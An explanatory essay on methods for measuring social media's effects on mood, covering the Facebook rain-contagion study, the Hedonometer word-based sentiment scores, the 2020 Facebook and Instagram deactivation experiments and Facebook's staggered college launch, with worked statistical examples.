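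The narrow margins of error also deserve some doubt. *Spurious Weather Effects* uses simulations to show that when both rainfall and the outcome follow regional patterns, standard tests can find a nonexistent effect in up to 99% of cases. Coviello and colleagues adjusted for cities and dates, but this doesn't remove a trend that affects only one region.

Even if the assumption holds, the method tracks what people write, which may differ from how they feel. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, describes large studies in which weather made little difference to the moods people reported. In one study of 1,233 Germans, weather had only very small associations with negative mood and none with positive mood. If rain changes what people write more than how they feel, the effect that spreads to other cities may also be mostly a change in wording.

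### Why direct manipulation had a smaller effect

The rain study and the 2012 experiment seem to contradict each other largely because they counted different things. The rain study's multiplier of 1.75 adds up the responses of all of a person's friends. If someone has 200 friends, 1.75 extra posts means about one friend in 114 writes one more positive post. The 2012 experiment measured each reader separately and found that filtering the feed changed people's wording by a fraction of a word. Measured per person, both effects are tiny.

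This doesn't remove the whole difference. Coviello and colleagues' equation has each person respond to the average of their friends' posts, so γ also measures how one person responds when all their friends change together. Filtering out half of the positive posts lowers the positive share of a feed by about 16 percentage points. With a multiplier of 1.75, the positive share of the reader's own posts would then fall by about 28 points, and the drop in the 2012 experiment was nowhere near that large. One reason may be that friends having a bad day also phone, text and comment, while Facebook filtered only the feed. But the gap is so wide that the rain multipliers are probably too high as well.

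### The ranking stayed the same

Facebook's software chose which posts to show throughout the study, in both wet and dry cities. The multiplier therefore combines how often the feed showed a friend's post, which ranking directly controls, with how strongly people reacted after seeing it. If ranking favoured cheerful posts in those years, they would have seemed more contagious than negative ones even if readers reacted equally to both.

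Rain changed what people posted but not how Facebook ranked posts, so the study doesn't show whether a different ranking would have spread moods less. To find out, Facebook could give a random group of users a chronological feed and calculate γ separately for them and for everyone else. A lower γ in the chronological group would mean that the ranking had been helping moods spread. A regulator would need Facebook's cooperation to run this test. Coviello and colleagues needed it too, since two of them worked at the company and users' data was analyzed on its servers. Even a clear difference in γ wouldn't show whether the ranking made people less happy overall, because the feed spreads good moods as well as bad ones.

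## Daily mood scores computed from social media text

Twitter (now X) was more open to researchers than Facebook because most posts were public and, until 2023, researchers could get large samples of them for free. Outsiders can use such a sample to compute a *sentiment time series*, a daily or weekly score of the emotion expressed in a large body of text. If the score fell just after the company changed how it ranked posts, the change might be the reason.

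In 2011, the sociologists Scott Golder and Michael Macy counted emotional words in tweets from around the world. Positive words were most common early in the morning and became rarer over the working day. They were more common at weekends, when the morning peak came about two hours later. Mood follows a daily rhythm, but *Large-scale patterns of self-reported mood and sleep across the day and week* says that positive feelings tend to peak in the middle of the day, so the words people tweet may not match their feelings hour by hour. *Twitter, time and emotions* (Mayor and Bietti, 2021) adds that the Twitter rhythms were measured with a single word list and could partly reflect which words were on it.

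### How the Hedonometer works

The Hedonometer, a project at the University of Vermont, published a daily happiness score for Twitter from 2008 onwards, with a few gaps. Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011) explain how they built it in *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*. They merged the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four sources (tweets, books, song lyrics and the *New York Times*) into a list of 10,222 words. Paid online workers then rated how each word made them feel, from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy), with 50 ratings per word. "Laughter" averaged 8.50, "food" 7.44, "truck" 5.48, "greed" 3.06 and "terrorist" 1.30.

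Words such as "the" (4.98) carry no emotion but are so common that they would swamp the rest. The team therefore dropped every word rated between 4 and 6. That left 3,686 words, which make up about 23% of the words in tweets. The day's score h is the average rating of those words, weighted by how often people used them:

h = Σ hᵢ·pᵢ

Here hᵢ is the rating of word i, and pᵢ is its share of all the scored words that day.

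Suppose people use only four words. The rating for "happy" comes from *Happiness and the Patterns of Life* (2013), and the others come from Dodds and colleagues.

| Word | Rating | Uses on Monday | Uses on Tuesday | Contribution to the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 8.30 | 4 | 3 | −0.145 |
| food | 7.44 | 4 | 3 | −0.059 |
| lost | 2.76 | 2 | 4 | −0.818 |
| the | 4.98 | 12 | 9 | dropped |
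| **Day's score** | | **6.848** | **5.826** | **−1.022** |

The last column is a *word shift*, which splits the change in the score among the words. Each word contributes

(hᵢ − h_Monday) × (pᵢ,Tuesday − pᵢ,Monday)

"Lost" is rated 4.088 below Monday's average, and its share of the scored words rose from 0.2 to 0.4, so it contributes −4.088 × 0.2, or −0.818, which is 80% of the fall. A researcher would then read some of the tweets to find out why people were writing "lost". On 24 May 2010, the real score dropped partly because the television drama *Lost* had just ended.

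Real scores move much less than this. Hedonometer's *API Endpoints* lists 6.095 for New Year's Day 2019 and 5.659 for 29 May 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. In the first three years, the happiest days were mostly holidays, above all Christmas, and the unhappiest followed deaths and disasters. The lowest score came with the news that US forces had killed Osama bin Laden, which many Americans celebrated. Hedonometer attributes this to people describing how "a very negatively viewed character met a very negative end". The score depends on both what people are writing about and how they feel about it, and Dodds and colleagues accept that it measures only how people appear to others.

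### Where text and surveys agree

Text scores track mood best when researchers follow one community from day to day. In *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022) placed a question under every article on the website of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, asking readers whether their mood on the previous day had been good or bad. They collected 268,128 answers over 20 days in November 2020. They also scored posts from the newspaper's forum over the same days with a word list and a trained classifier, and averaged the two scores. The averaged daily score had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of readers reporting a good mood.

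Mood scores from Austrian tweets had a correlation of 0.63 with the survey results, although most of the people who posted them had probably never seen the survey. The correlation rose to 0.90 when the researchers assumed that Twitter lagged the survey by a day, but they added that adjustment after seeing the data. The test also lasted only 20 days, and it has fewer than 20 independent data points because each text score covers three days of posts and so shares most of its material with the scores next to it. Austria was in a pandemic lockdown at the time, and news bad enough to move both measures will produce a high correlation even if the text scores can't detect small shifts in mood.

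*Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021) compared 1.5 billion British tweets, posted over two years, with a weekly YouGov survey of about 2,000 people. The researchers registered their predictions for the final months in advance.

| Survey answer | Scoring method | Correlation up to October 2020 | Correlation in the later prediction period |
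|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | Word list | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Sad | Trained classifier | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Scared | Word list | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Scared | Trained classifier | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Happy | Word list | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Happy | Trained classifier | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The results for sadness hold up with either method. The early figures for fear are partly due to the huge spike at the start of the pandemic, and they fall once it has passed. The word list is close to useless for measuring happiness. The Hedonometer uses a different list, but it also depends heavily on positive words, so this result is a reason to be cautious about using it. Surveys are noisy too. Garcia and colleagues found that parallel weekly polls of support for Joe Biden in 2020 had a correlation of only 0.66.

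Tweets surprisingly match a survey of the general public even though Twitter's users are far from typical, possibly because people tweet about other people's feelings. Tweets containing a word for sadness were 75% more likely than others to refer to a third person. Mixing the feelings of people who use the feed with those of people who never see it makes the series a better measure of the country's mood, but less useful for studying Twitter's effect.

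### Where they part

Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, compared places instead of days. They scored over a billion tweets from 1,208 US counties and checked the scores against 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey. Scores from the Hedonometer's word list had a correlation of −0.27 with life satisfaction, so counties with higher scores tended to report lower satisfaction.

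A few very common words caused most of the error in these scores. People wrote "lol", "love" and "good" more often in poorer and less happy counties, and the misleading positive words were especially common in the South. Removing 15 words from the Hedonometer's list raised its correlation with reported happiness from −0.07 to 0.16, which is positive but still weak.

The trained models' estimates always correlated with the survey measures in the expected direction. The best model's correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.64, partly because the researchers had trained it on the county survey answers. When they adjusted for income and education, most of the associations between language and wellbeing shrank substantially, so some of what the models detect is probably wealth.

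These results are compatible with the Austrian ones. If people in Alabama write "lol" more often than people in Minnesota, they do so every day, and the habit cancels out when researchers compare Alabama today with Alabama yesterday. Averaging over thousands of people also removes much of the noise that made individuals' posts a poor guide to their feelings in Panger's study. A daily series can therefore work even with a crude word list, as long as people's writing habits stay the same. Those habits change over several years, and a new ranking system might change them within a week.

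### Could the score reveal an algorithm change?

An *interrupted time series* compares the trend before a dated change with the trend after it. For a change on day T, the usual equation is:

hₜ = a + b·t + c·Dₜ + d·(t − T)·Dₜ + eₜ

Dₜ is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. The old trend is a + b·t, c is the jump on day T, d is the change in slope, and eₜ is everything else that moves the score on day t. The method assumes the old trend would have continued if the company had not changed the ranking.

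The jump caused by a ranking change may be too small to see. If a change altered everyone's wording on Twitter as much as cutting positive posts did in the 2012 Facebook experiment, and the positive and negative words involved had typical ratings of 7 and 3, the Hedonometer's score would fall by about 0.01. The score rose by 0.026 between 19 and 20 March 2020, with no known connection to ranking. The effect could be larger if users passed it on to one another, but it would have to be several times larger to stand out.

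Adding more days of data improves the estimate only slowly. Suppose the daily score typically strays 0.03 from its trend, and there are 90 days of data on each side of the change. The standard error of the jump (the typical size of the error in estimating it) is about 0.009 if every day is independent, but more than 0.03 if good and bad spells last about two weeks. With spells that long, reducing the standard error to 0.005, which is barely enough to detect a jump of 0.01, would take about eleven years of data on each side.

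Large changes in the score are easy to detect, but their causes are hard to identify. The Hedonometer's score was 5.870 on 26 May 2020 and 5.659 three days later. If Twitter had changed its ranking on 27 May, the new ranking would have appeared to do about twenty times as much harm as in the Facebook example. A word shift would show that people were writing about police and protests, and a researcher could remove those tweets. But a feed might lower people's mood by showing them more news of violence, and removing the tweets would then remove part of the feed's effect.

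A better remedy is to compare the scores with a series affected by the same news but not by the ranking change, such as one from another platform or in another language. The Hedonometer has separate series for Spanish, Arabic and several other languages. These would be useful if Twitter changed the ranking for English speakers first, though news from Minneapolis affects Korean tweets less than American ones.

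The score can also move because the people posting have changed. Suppose 5% of users leave, and their tweets scored 0.2 higher than everyone else's. The average falls by 0.01, the same as in the Facebook example, even though nobody's mood has changed. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, USC Viterbi (2022) warned that departures would affect datasets and the studies built on them. Vachuska (2022), in *Inter-City Emotional Synchrony Is Conditional on Mobility Patterns*, dealt with a related problem by comparing each person's tweets with that person's own average. This keeps the score from moving just because different people are posting, but it can't recover the mood of people who have stopped.

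Another reason Musk's takeover would be a poor test of ranking is that an interrupted time series can estimate only the combined effect of everything that changed. Bisbee and Munger (2024) point out in *The Vibes Are Off* that the takeover brought sweeping changes to data access, the handling of misinformation and the platform's features.

The way people use words can also change. Pellert and colleagues removed "treatment" and "heal" from their list of positive words because the pandemic had put them in the news. Automated accounts, or bots, are another problem because the Hedonometer gives their words the same weight as people's. If Twitter deleted a network of cheerful advertising bots in the week of a ranking change, the score would drop.

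Ranking can also change the score by altering who posts. If a new feed gives angry posts more replies, angry users may post more and others may lose interest. The score would then fall even if nobody felt worse, because the Hedonometer pools all the words, which gives someone who tweets fifty times a day far more influence than someone who tweets once. The score could also miss a real decline in mood, since people whom the feed makes miserable may stop posting.

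Posts about AI products can also mislead as a measure of mood, because they express opinions of the product. Users may praise a new model that hasn't affected their mood, or complain about one that has improved it. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked the tone of Reddit posts about chatbots around the release of new models. Among Google's releases, Gemini 2.5 coincided with the largest rise in positive posts, 3.7 percentage points, but this doesn't show that users' mood improved.

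### Posts that people didn't write

All of these problems existed in 2011, before machine-written text became common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

The share of machine-written text varies more on social media. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) looked for machine-written comments in 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024 and found few overall, but up to 9% in some communities in some months. The study counted a comment only if its detector was at least 99% confident, and lowering that threshold to 95% doubled the estimate. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that machine-written comments grew no faster in communities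 where people go for information than in comparison communities. This comparison would not detect an equal rise across all of Reddit.

LinkedIn seems to have much more AI-generated text. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran a detector on 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026, and it classified 23% of them as AI-generated. It also classified 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT as AI-generated, and nearly all of those must be false alarms. If the false-alarm rate hasn't changed, at least 18% of the recent posts really were AI-generated.

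AI-written text can make a mood score too high or too low, depending on the platform. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments expressed more admiration and appreciation than human ones in all five types of Reddit community they studied. But on LinkedIn, posts with more AI writing were very slightly less positive than the same author's other posts. A review, *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), found that AI text is consistently more neutral than human text, but that studies disagree about whether it is more positive or negative.

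A sudden rise in AI text is a bigger problem for an interrupted time series than a gradual one. If the AI share of posts grew by 8 percentage points a year and AI text scored 0.1 higher than human text, the average score would rise by 0.008 a year, and the trend line would absorb most of that. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) describes a sudden change. After a petition website added an AI writing tool, the average petition became modestly more positive, probably because of the tool's style rather than a change in the petitioners' mood. If a social network launched a writing assistant and a new ranking system in the same month, a similar shift in style could be mistaken for an effect of the ranking system on users' mood.

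Filtering out machine-written posts isn't yet practical for a series like the Hedonometer, because detectors need texts longer than most tweets. La Cava and colleagues analysed only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), which excluded about three quarters of their collection. Wu and colleagues required at least 50 words.

### The end of the Twitter series

Whether tweets still measure people's mood now has little practical importance for people outside the company, because Twitter ended free access to its data in February 2023, as The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) reported. The Hedonometer used a feed of about 10% of all tweets, which the new prices also covered, according to *The Gradual Disappearance of Twitter*. Hedonometer's *Average Happiness for Twitter* offers no year after 2023. The tweet archive behind *The Human Flourishing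 Geographic Index* (2025), which maps wellbeing across US counties, stops on 12 July 2023.

In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024) put the price of Twitter's top tier of API access at $42,000 a month. They counted 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The number had grown by a median of 25% a year, then fell by 13% after the company began to charge. They expect a further decline, because much of the 2024 research probably used data collected earlier.

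Old tweets can't show the effect of a new algorithm. Researchers also can't easily remove bots from the new data they do obtain, since *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) warns that nobody can reliably check bot detectors for X without up-to-date samples. X still has all the data it would need to measure the effect, including the exact date of each ranking change and a record of which users saw it. A regulator that wanted a mood series for X would have to get the data from the company, and could then ask for scores per user instead of per word.

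Researchers can still apply the Hedonometer's word list to any text they can collect. *Story and essential meaning dynamics in Bangladesh's July 2024 Student-People's Uprising* (2025) applied it to public comments from three weeks of protests, and the score fell sharply after several protesters were killed. For part of that period, an internet blackout kept the people it cut off from commenting.

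## Paying 35,000 people to leave Facebook or Instagram

Researchers can pay a random group of people to stop using a platform and then ask them how they feel, instead of scoring posts. Allcott and colleagues ran the two largest experiments of this kind in the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, one with 19,857 Facebook users and the other with 15,585 Instagram users. They mainly wanted to know how the platforms affected politics, so only three questions in a much longer survey were about mood.

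### Why the control group left too

In early September 2020, Meta put invitations at the top of the feeds of randomly chosen American adults. People who clicked saw a list of weekly payments and ticked the ones they would accept for staying off the platform. Only those willing to leave for $25 a week could join. After a first survey, the researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay away for six weeks, and offered the other 73%, the control group, $25 to stay away for one week. The uneven split saved money because each six-week break cost six times as much as a one-week break.

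Meta began deactivating both groups' accounts on 23 September. It restored the control group's accounts on 30 September and the others on 4 November, the day after the election. Messenger and WhatsApp kept working throughout.

Everyone in the study, including the control group, left Facebook or Instagram for at least a week, so the groups differed only in the length of the break and the size of the payment. A control group that carried on as normal would have been a poor comparison, because people who give up Facebook for a study may guess what the researchers hope to find and say they feel better, while those who give up nothing may not finish the surveys. The final survey opened on 4 November and asked about the previous four weeks, which did not include the control group's week away.

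The extra $125 is a small flaw, since the prospect of money can cheer people up. It probably had little effect on mood, given that participants who earned $50,000 to $100,000 a year scored only 0.16 SD higher on the mood index than those who earned less than $50,000.

Not everyone stayed away. During the five weeks when only the long-break group was supposed to be off the platform, 15–20% of that group used it on a typical day, compared with about 90% of the control group. Dropping the people who came back would have spoiled the random assignment, because they may have been lonelier or more bored than those who held out. The researchers instead kept everyone in their assigned group and used the assignment as an instrument, much as the Facebook rainfall study used the weather. For each person they calculated

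D = 1 − U/Ū

where U is the share of days on which that person used the platform and Ū is the control group's average. D is 1 for someone who never logged in and 0 for someone who used the platform as often as the average control participant. Assignment to the long break raised D by 0.871 on Facebook and 0.893 on Instagram. The effect of staying away completely is the difference in mood between the assigned groups divided by that number. On Facebook, a difference of about 0.052 SD becomes 0.052/0.871, or 0.060 SD.

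### A small improvement

| | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Mood index (SD) | +0.060 | +0.041 |
| Happiness (SD) | +0.064 | +0.044 |
| Depression, reversed (SD) | +0.039 | +0.026 |
| Anxiety, reversed (SD) | +0.028 | +0.024 |
| P value for the index | below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| q value for the index | 0.002 | 0.139 |
| Median user moves to percentile | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Share of an average psychological intervention | 22% | 15% |

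The q values correct for the number of tests. The researchers had 61 main outcomes, nearly all of them political, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck. A q of 0.139 means that if they accepted every result at least as strong as this one, they should expect about 14% of those results to be false. The Instagram result therefore missed the 5% limit they had set in advance. That limit is arguably too strict for a reader interested only in mood, since Instagram's effect on mood doesn't depend on how many questions the survey asked about voting. The Instagram effect is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for Facebook.

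The paper's text swaps the two percentages in the last row of the table, giving 15% for Facebook and 22% for Instagram. Leaving Facebook had an effect of 0.060 SD, which is 22% of the average intervention's 0.27 SD. Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being* repeats the mistake in a caption.

Commentators disagreed about whether effects of this size matter. Reason (2025) saw little evidence that social media hurts its users, and Marginal Revolution's *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025) suggested that the platforms offer practical benefits with "only a very modest annoyance". In *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?* (2025), the two lead researchers, Allcott and Gentzkow, called the effects "meaningful, but perhaps smaller than social media's fiercest critics might expect". "Modest annoyance" seems fair for the typical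 user, but a drop of that size across 100 million people could still put about a million more of them in distress.

Reason also pointed out that eight of the 27 co-authors worked at Meta. Meta paid for the research, and its staff did much of the initial analysis. The outside academics took no money from Meta, registered their plan before they had the results, and had the final say over the text. Meta could ask for changes only to protect confidential or personal information.

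### Young women on Instagram

Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the mood index by 0.111 SD (p = 0.002). The estimate for every other group of Instagram users was less than half as large and indistinguishable from zero. Leaving Facebook improved the index more for people aged 35 and over than for younger people.

These analyses were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to them in advance. They made nine such comparisons across the two platforms, and the test of whether the four Instagram groups differed gave a p value of 0.062. If the nine tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p value that low about 44% of the time. But people had worried about young women on Instagram well before the experiment, so this was an obvious group to examine. The finding is weak evidence on its own, but it is a good reason to run a trial with young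 women only.

People who started out in a worse emotional state did not benefit more from leaving, although the lead researchers' earlier Facebook trial, with 1,661 people in 2018, had suggested they would. But Allcott and colleagues compared the half of participants who started out in a better emotional state with the half who started out in a worse one, which would probably miss a large effect on the most distressed 2%.

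### Where the time went

About a quarter of participants let the researchers collect enough phone-use data to measure what replaced the app they left. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. They spent 4 more minutes a day on Instagram. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time didn't measurably fall. They spent a few more minutes a day on each of several other apps, such as TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter.

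The experiments therefore compare one app with other apps. If a person's usual time on Instagram lowers their mood by m, and the same time on the replacement apps lowers it by s, the measured effect is m − s. If TikTok and YouTube were as bad for mood as Instagram, the researchers would have found no effect, however harmful all three were. A regulator considering restrictions on Instagram alone needs to know m − s, because users would switch in much the same way. The result is much less useful for deciding whether to restrict all such apps, and Allcott and Gentzkow think blocking more apps could have had a larger effect.

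The tracking also suggests that people who left Instagram felt better for some reason other than spending less time on their phones and more with their friends. Something about Instagram itself seems to have been worse for them than what they did instead. The experiment can't show what it was, because leaving removes friends' photos, adverts and the feed's ranking together. To isolate the effect of the ranking, researchers have to change it while people keep using the platform.

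### The same people without the experiment

Most research on social media and mood involves no experiment. One review cited by Allcott and colleagues covered 226 correlational studies. The two deactivation trials gave the researchers a rare chance to check correlational methods, because they had the usual data on people's use and mood and had also measured how the same people responded to leaving.

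The researchers tried three common methods. They compared heavy users with light users in the weeks before the experiment, made the same comparison after adjusting for characteristics such as demographics, and followed each person over time to see whether their mood changed when their use changed.

| Method | Facebook (SD) | Instagram (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −0.068 (0.015) | −0.045 (0.016) |
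| Heavy users against light users | −0.029 (0.009) | +0.001 (0.010) |
| The same, with adjustments | −0.028 (0.011) | +0.030 (0.012) |
| Changes within each person, with adjustments | −0.026 (0.012) | −0.048 (0.014) |

Each figure is the change in the mood index associated with spending as much time on the platform as the average participant did. Standard errors are in brackets. The experimental figures are negative because they describe using the platform instead of leaving it, and they differ slightly from 0.060 and 0.041 because use is measured in minutes instead of days.

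On Facebook, all three methods got the direction right but found less than half the effect measured in the experiment. On Instagram, the simple comparison found no relationship, while the adjusted comparison found a statistically significant tendency for people who used Instagram more to be happier. The within-person method was almost exactly right for Instagram, even though it badly underestimated the effect for Facebook. Without the experiment, nobody could have known which of these estimates to trust.

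The errors come from confounding. Suppose that

mood = a + τ·use + u

where τ is the true effect of use and u is the sum of all other influences. In a large sample, a comparison of heavy and light users gives

τ + Cov(use, u)/Var(use)

The second term is the error. If people who would be unhappy anyway use the platform more, the covariance is negative and the platform looks worse than it is. The reverse is true if people who would be happy anyway use it more.

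For example, suppose half of Instagram's users are sociable and use it for 1.5 times the average time, while the rest use it for half the average time. Suppose also that the sociable half would be 0.075 SD happier than the rest if nobody used Instagram. Their extra use equals one average dose, which lowers their happiness by 0.045 SD. They are still 0.075 − 0.045 = 0.030 SD happier than the rest, which is the adjusted figure in the table, so a researcher would conclude that Instagram makes people happier.

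Adjusting for more factors doesn't always help. Women in the study scored 0.22 SD lower than men on the mood index. If women also use Instagram more, a raw comparison makes Instagram look worse than it is, which partly cancels the error from sociable people. After adjusting for gender, the error from sociable people is no longer offset. Something like this may explain why the adjusted Instagram estimate was further from the experimental result than the raw one.

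Following the same person over time controls for lasting traits such as sociability, but not for events that affect both mood and Facebook use. A new baby may make someone happier and lead them to post photos on Facebook, which would hide any harm Facebook does. A breakup may lower someone's mood and keep them scrolling late at night, which would exaggerate that harm.

Even for Facebook alone, the error changed direction between 2018 and 2020. In the 2018 trial, the raw comparison of heavy and light users suggested a harm of about 0.23 SD, more than double the experimental effect of 0.09 SD. In 2020, the same kind of comparison suggested a harm less than half the experimental effect.

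Some of the gap may not be error. The experiment measures the effect of stopping completely, whereas the other methods mostly compare more use with less. If the first ten minutes a day cause most of the harm, stopping will have a larger effect than a comparison of heavy and light users would suggest, even with no confounding. The gaps for Facebook are only a little more than two standard errors wide. Everyone in the data was an adult willing to leave for $25 a week, so the errors may differ among other groups, such as teenagers. But none of this easily explains an Instagram estimate with the wrong sign.

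A bigger sample wouldn't have helped either. The adjusted Instagram estimate already used 15,585 people and had a small standard error, so more data would only have made the wrong estimate look more precise. To detect an effect of 0.05 SD without an experiment, a regulator would need to keep bias from confounding well below 0.05 SD, but most of the errors in these comparisons were about that size or larger.

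### Smaller trials and larger effects

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier randomised trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The average effect, giving more weight to the more precise trials, was 0.11 SD, nearly twice their own result for Facebook. Results ranged from 0.02 SD in a trial of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a trial of 140.

Newer reviews also include trials in which people cut down on social media without quitting. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* reports an average improvement in depression symptoms of 0.28 SD, about the same as from the average psychological intervention. In *Am I Happier Without You?*, Liu, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) say that research on short breaks has produced mixed results.

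Even well-run small trials can exaggerate an effect. *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem* (Maerevoet, Van de Casteele and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 young adults who were asked to limit social media to 30 minutes a day with 32 who had no limit. With groups that small, a difference usually has to reach about 0.5 SD to be statistically significant, although adjusting for people's earlier scores can lower this threshold. If the true effect is 0.06 SD, such a trial can reach significance only by overestimating it several times over. Journals that prefer significant results will then publish mostly overestimates.

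Expectations may also inflate the results of small trials, since many control groups carry on as normal and know they are giving up nothing. Or the effects may really be larger, because many of these trials restrict several platforms at once and recruit students. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) reviewed only randomised trials in *The effects of social media restriction*. The 32 articles covered 5,544 people, fewer than a third as many as finished the Facebook experiment, and their average age was 23.

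*Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* found that trials targeting more platforms didn't have significantly larger effects, which is weak evidence against the idea that broader restrictions explain the gap. An effect of 0.06 SD is more believable for an average adult who gives up one app. The effect could well be larger for a student who gives up all social media, but no trial has been big enough to measure it precisely.

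### Giving up AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues used the same design for chatbots in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, published in November 2026. They recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users and had 306 give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants, so people couldn't simply switch from ChatGPT to a rival.

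The long break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the short one, and people reported seeing more of others in person. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks rather than company. Some said that during the break they asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked an AI. A chatbot could plausibly make people lonelier by replacing these conversations, even if they never discuss their feelings with it.

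Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state, but their trial was too small to rule out an effect like the one found for Facebook. The standard error for loneliness was about 0.05 SD. If the estimate for emotional state was about as precise, the trial would usually miss an effect of 0.06 SD.

Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. By then only 76% of the long-break group and 66% of the control group were still answering, so some of that difference may reflect who dropped out.

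### Who took part and who didn't

Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, of whom 673,388 clicked on the invitation, 43,249 agreed to the terms and enrolled, and 17,802 finished the final survey. The results exclude anyone who would have wanted $50 a week to leave. They may value Facebook because it is good for them, or they may find it hard to stop even though it makes them miserable, so the effect of leaving could be smaller or larger for them than 0.060 SD.

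The low response rate also limits how small an effect researchers can find this way. With 17,802 people, the Facebook experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.043 SD. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 SD, it would have needed about 19 times as many people, or more than 300,000. At the same response rate, Meta would have had to invite about 200 million users.

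Participants knew they had given up Facebook, so their expectations could have influenced their answers. The consent form described a study about elections, which gave them little reason to think the researchers were interested in their mood. Still, an effect this small could arise if only about 5 people in 100 gave a slightly happier answer because they expected a break to do them good.

People on the long break were also about two percentage points more likely to finish the final survey. To see how much this could have distorted the results, Allcott and colleagues estimated the effect of being assigned to the long break under the most extreme assumptions about the people who dropped out. For Facebook, the effect stayed above zero, between 0.003 and 0.094 SD. For Instagram, it ranged from −0.011 to 0.092 SD, so dropouts alone could in principle explain the result.

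If Facebook had upset people mainly by showing them election news, the most politically active users should have gained the most from leaving. The researchers found no significant difference between them and other users, which makes the study's timing around an election less of a concern. Even so, the control group's mood was about 0.07 SD lower around the election than in September, so a trial in a quieter month might give a different result.

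Participants also left individually, so the experiments can't show what happens when everyone around a person joins or leaves too. Facebook's launch at US colleges in 2004 and 2005 is closer to that situation because it reached whole campuses at once.

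## Staggered launches and national bans as natural experiments

When a platform opens at a college, a student's friends start using it within the same few weeks. Studying a launch can therefore capture effects on the whole community, including people who never join, that a trial in which individuals quit misses.

### Comparing changes

A before-and-after comparison at one college would attribute everything else that happened that year to the platform, including bad news and a hard winter. *Difference-in-differences* deals with this by subtracting the change over the same period in a place that hasn't got the platform yet. Suppose these percentages of students report severe distress:

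| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College that gets the platform | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| College still waiting | 17 | 19 | +2 |

The estimated effect is (24 − 20) − (19 − 17), or 2 percentage points. The first college's higher initial distress doesn't affect the estimate, because the calculation uses only the changes.

The calculation relies on the *parallel-trends assumption*, which here means that distress at the first college would also have risen by 2 points without the platform. If it would have risen by 3 points anyway, perhaps because the college was becoming more competitive, the true effect is only 1 point. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the platform, but they can check whether distress at the two colleges followed the same trend in earlier years. If it did, the assumption is more believable, though that wouldn't prove it.

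With only two colleges, a scandal or a suicide on one campus could produce the whole result. A staggered launch gives much better evidence, because many colleges get the platform on different dates and local events are unlikely to follow the same schedule.

### Facebook's launch at US colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it opened to the general public in September 2006. To join, students needed an email address from a college that already had access. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges had an average of 86 users for every 100 undergraduates.

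*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this launch to estimate Facebook's effect on students. The researchers collected launch dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the most recently added colleges. They measured mental health with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey, from spring 2000 to spring 2008. The survey didn't ask about Facebook, so they compared students at colleges that had Facebook with students at colleges that didn't, whether or not the students had joined.

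In simplified form, their equation is:

Y = college + wave + β·F + controls + error

Y is a student's score on an index of poor mental health, which combines symptoms such as hopelessness and anxiety with treatment for depression. F is 1 if Facebook had reached the student's college and 0 if not. The college term removes lasting differences between colleges, and the wave term removes anything that affected all students in the same survey round. β is the difference-in-differences estimate.

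Mental health worsened by 0.085 SD after Facebook arrived at a college, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.15. When the researchers adjusted only for groups of colleges with the same launch semester, the estimate was 0.124 SD. Colleges chose each time whether to run the survey, so about a third of that larger figure probably came from changes in which colleges took part.

Braghieri and colleagues estimate that 0.085 SD corresponds to a rise from 25% to 27% in the share of students with depression on a standard questionnaire. The harm was larger among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits put them at higher risk of mental illness. In the most vulnerable fifth, the index of diagnosis and treatment for depression rose by 0.063 SD, about four times as much as in the least vulnerable fifth.

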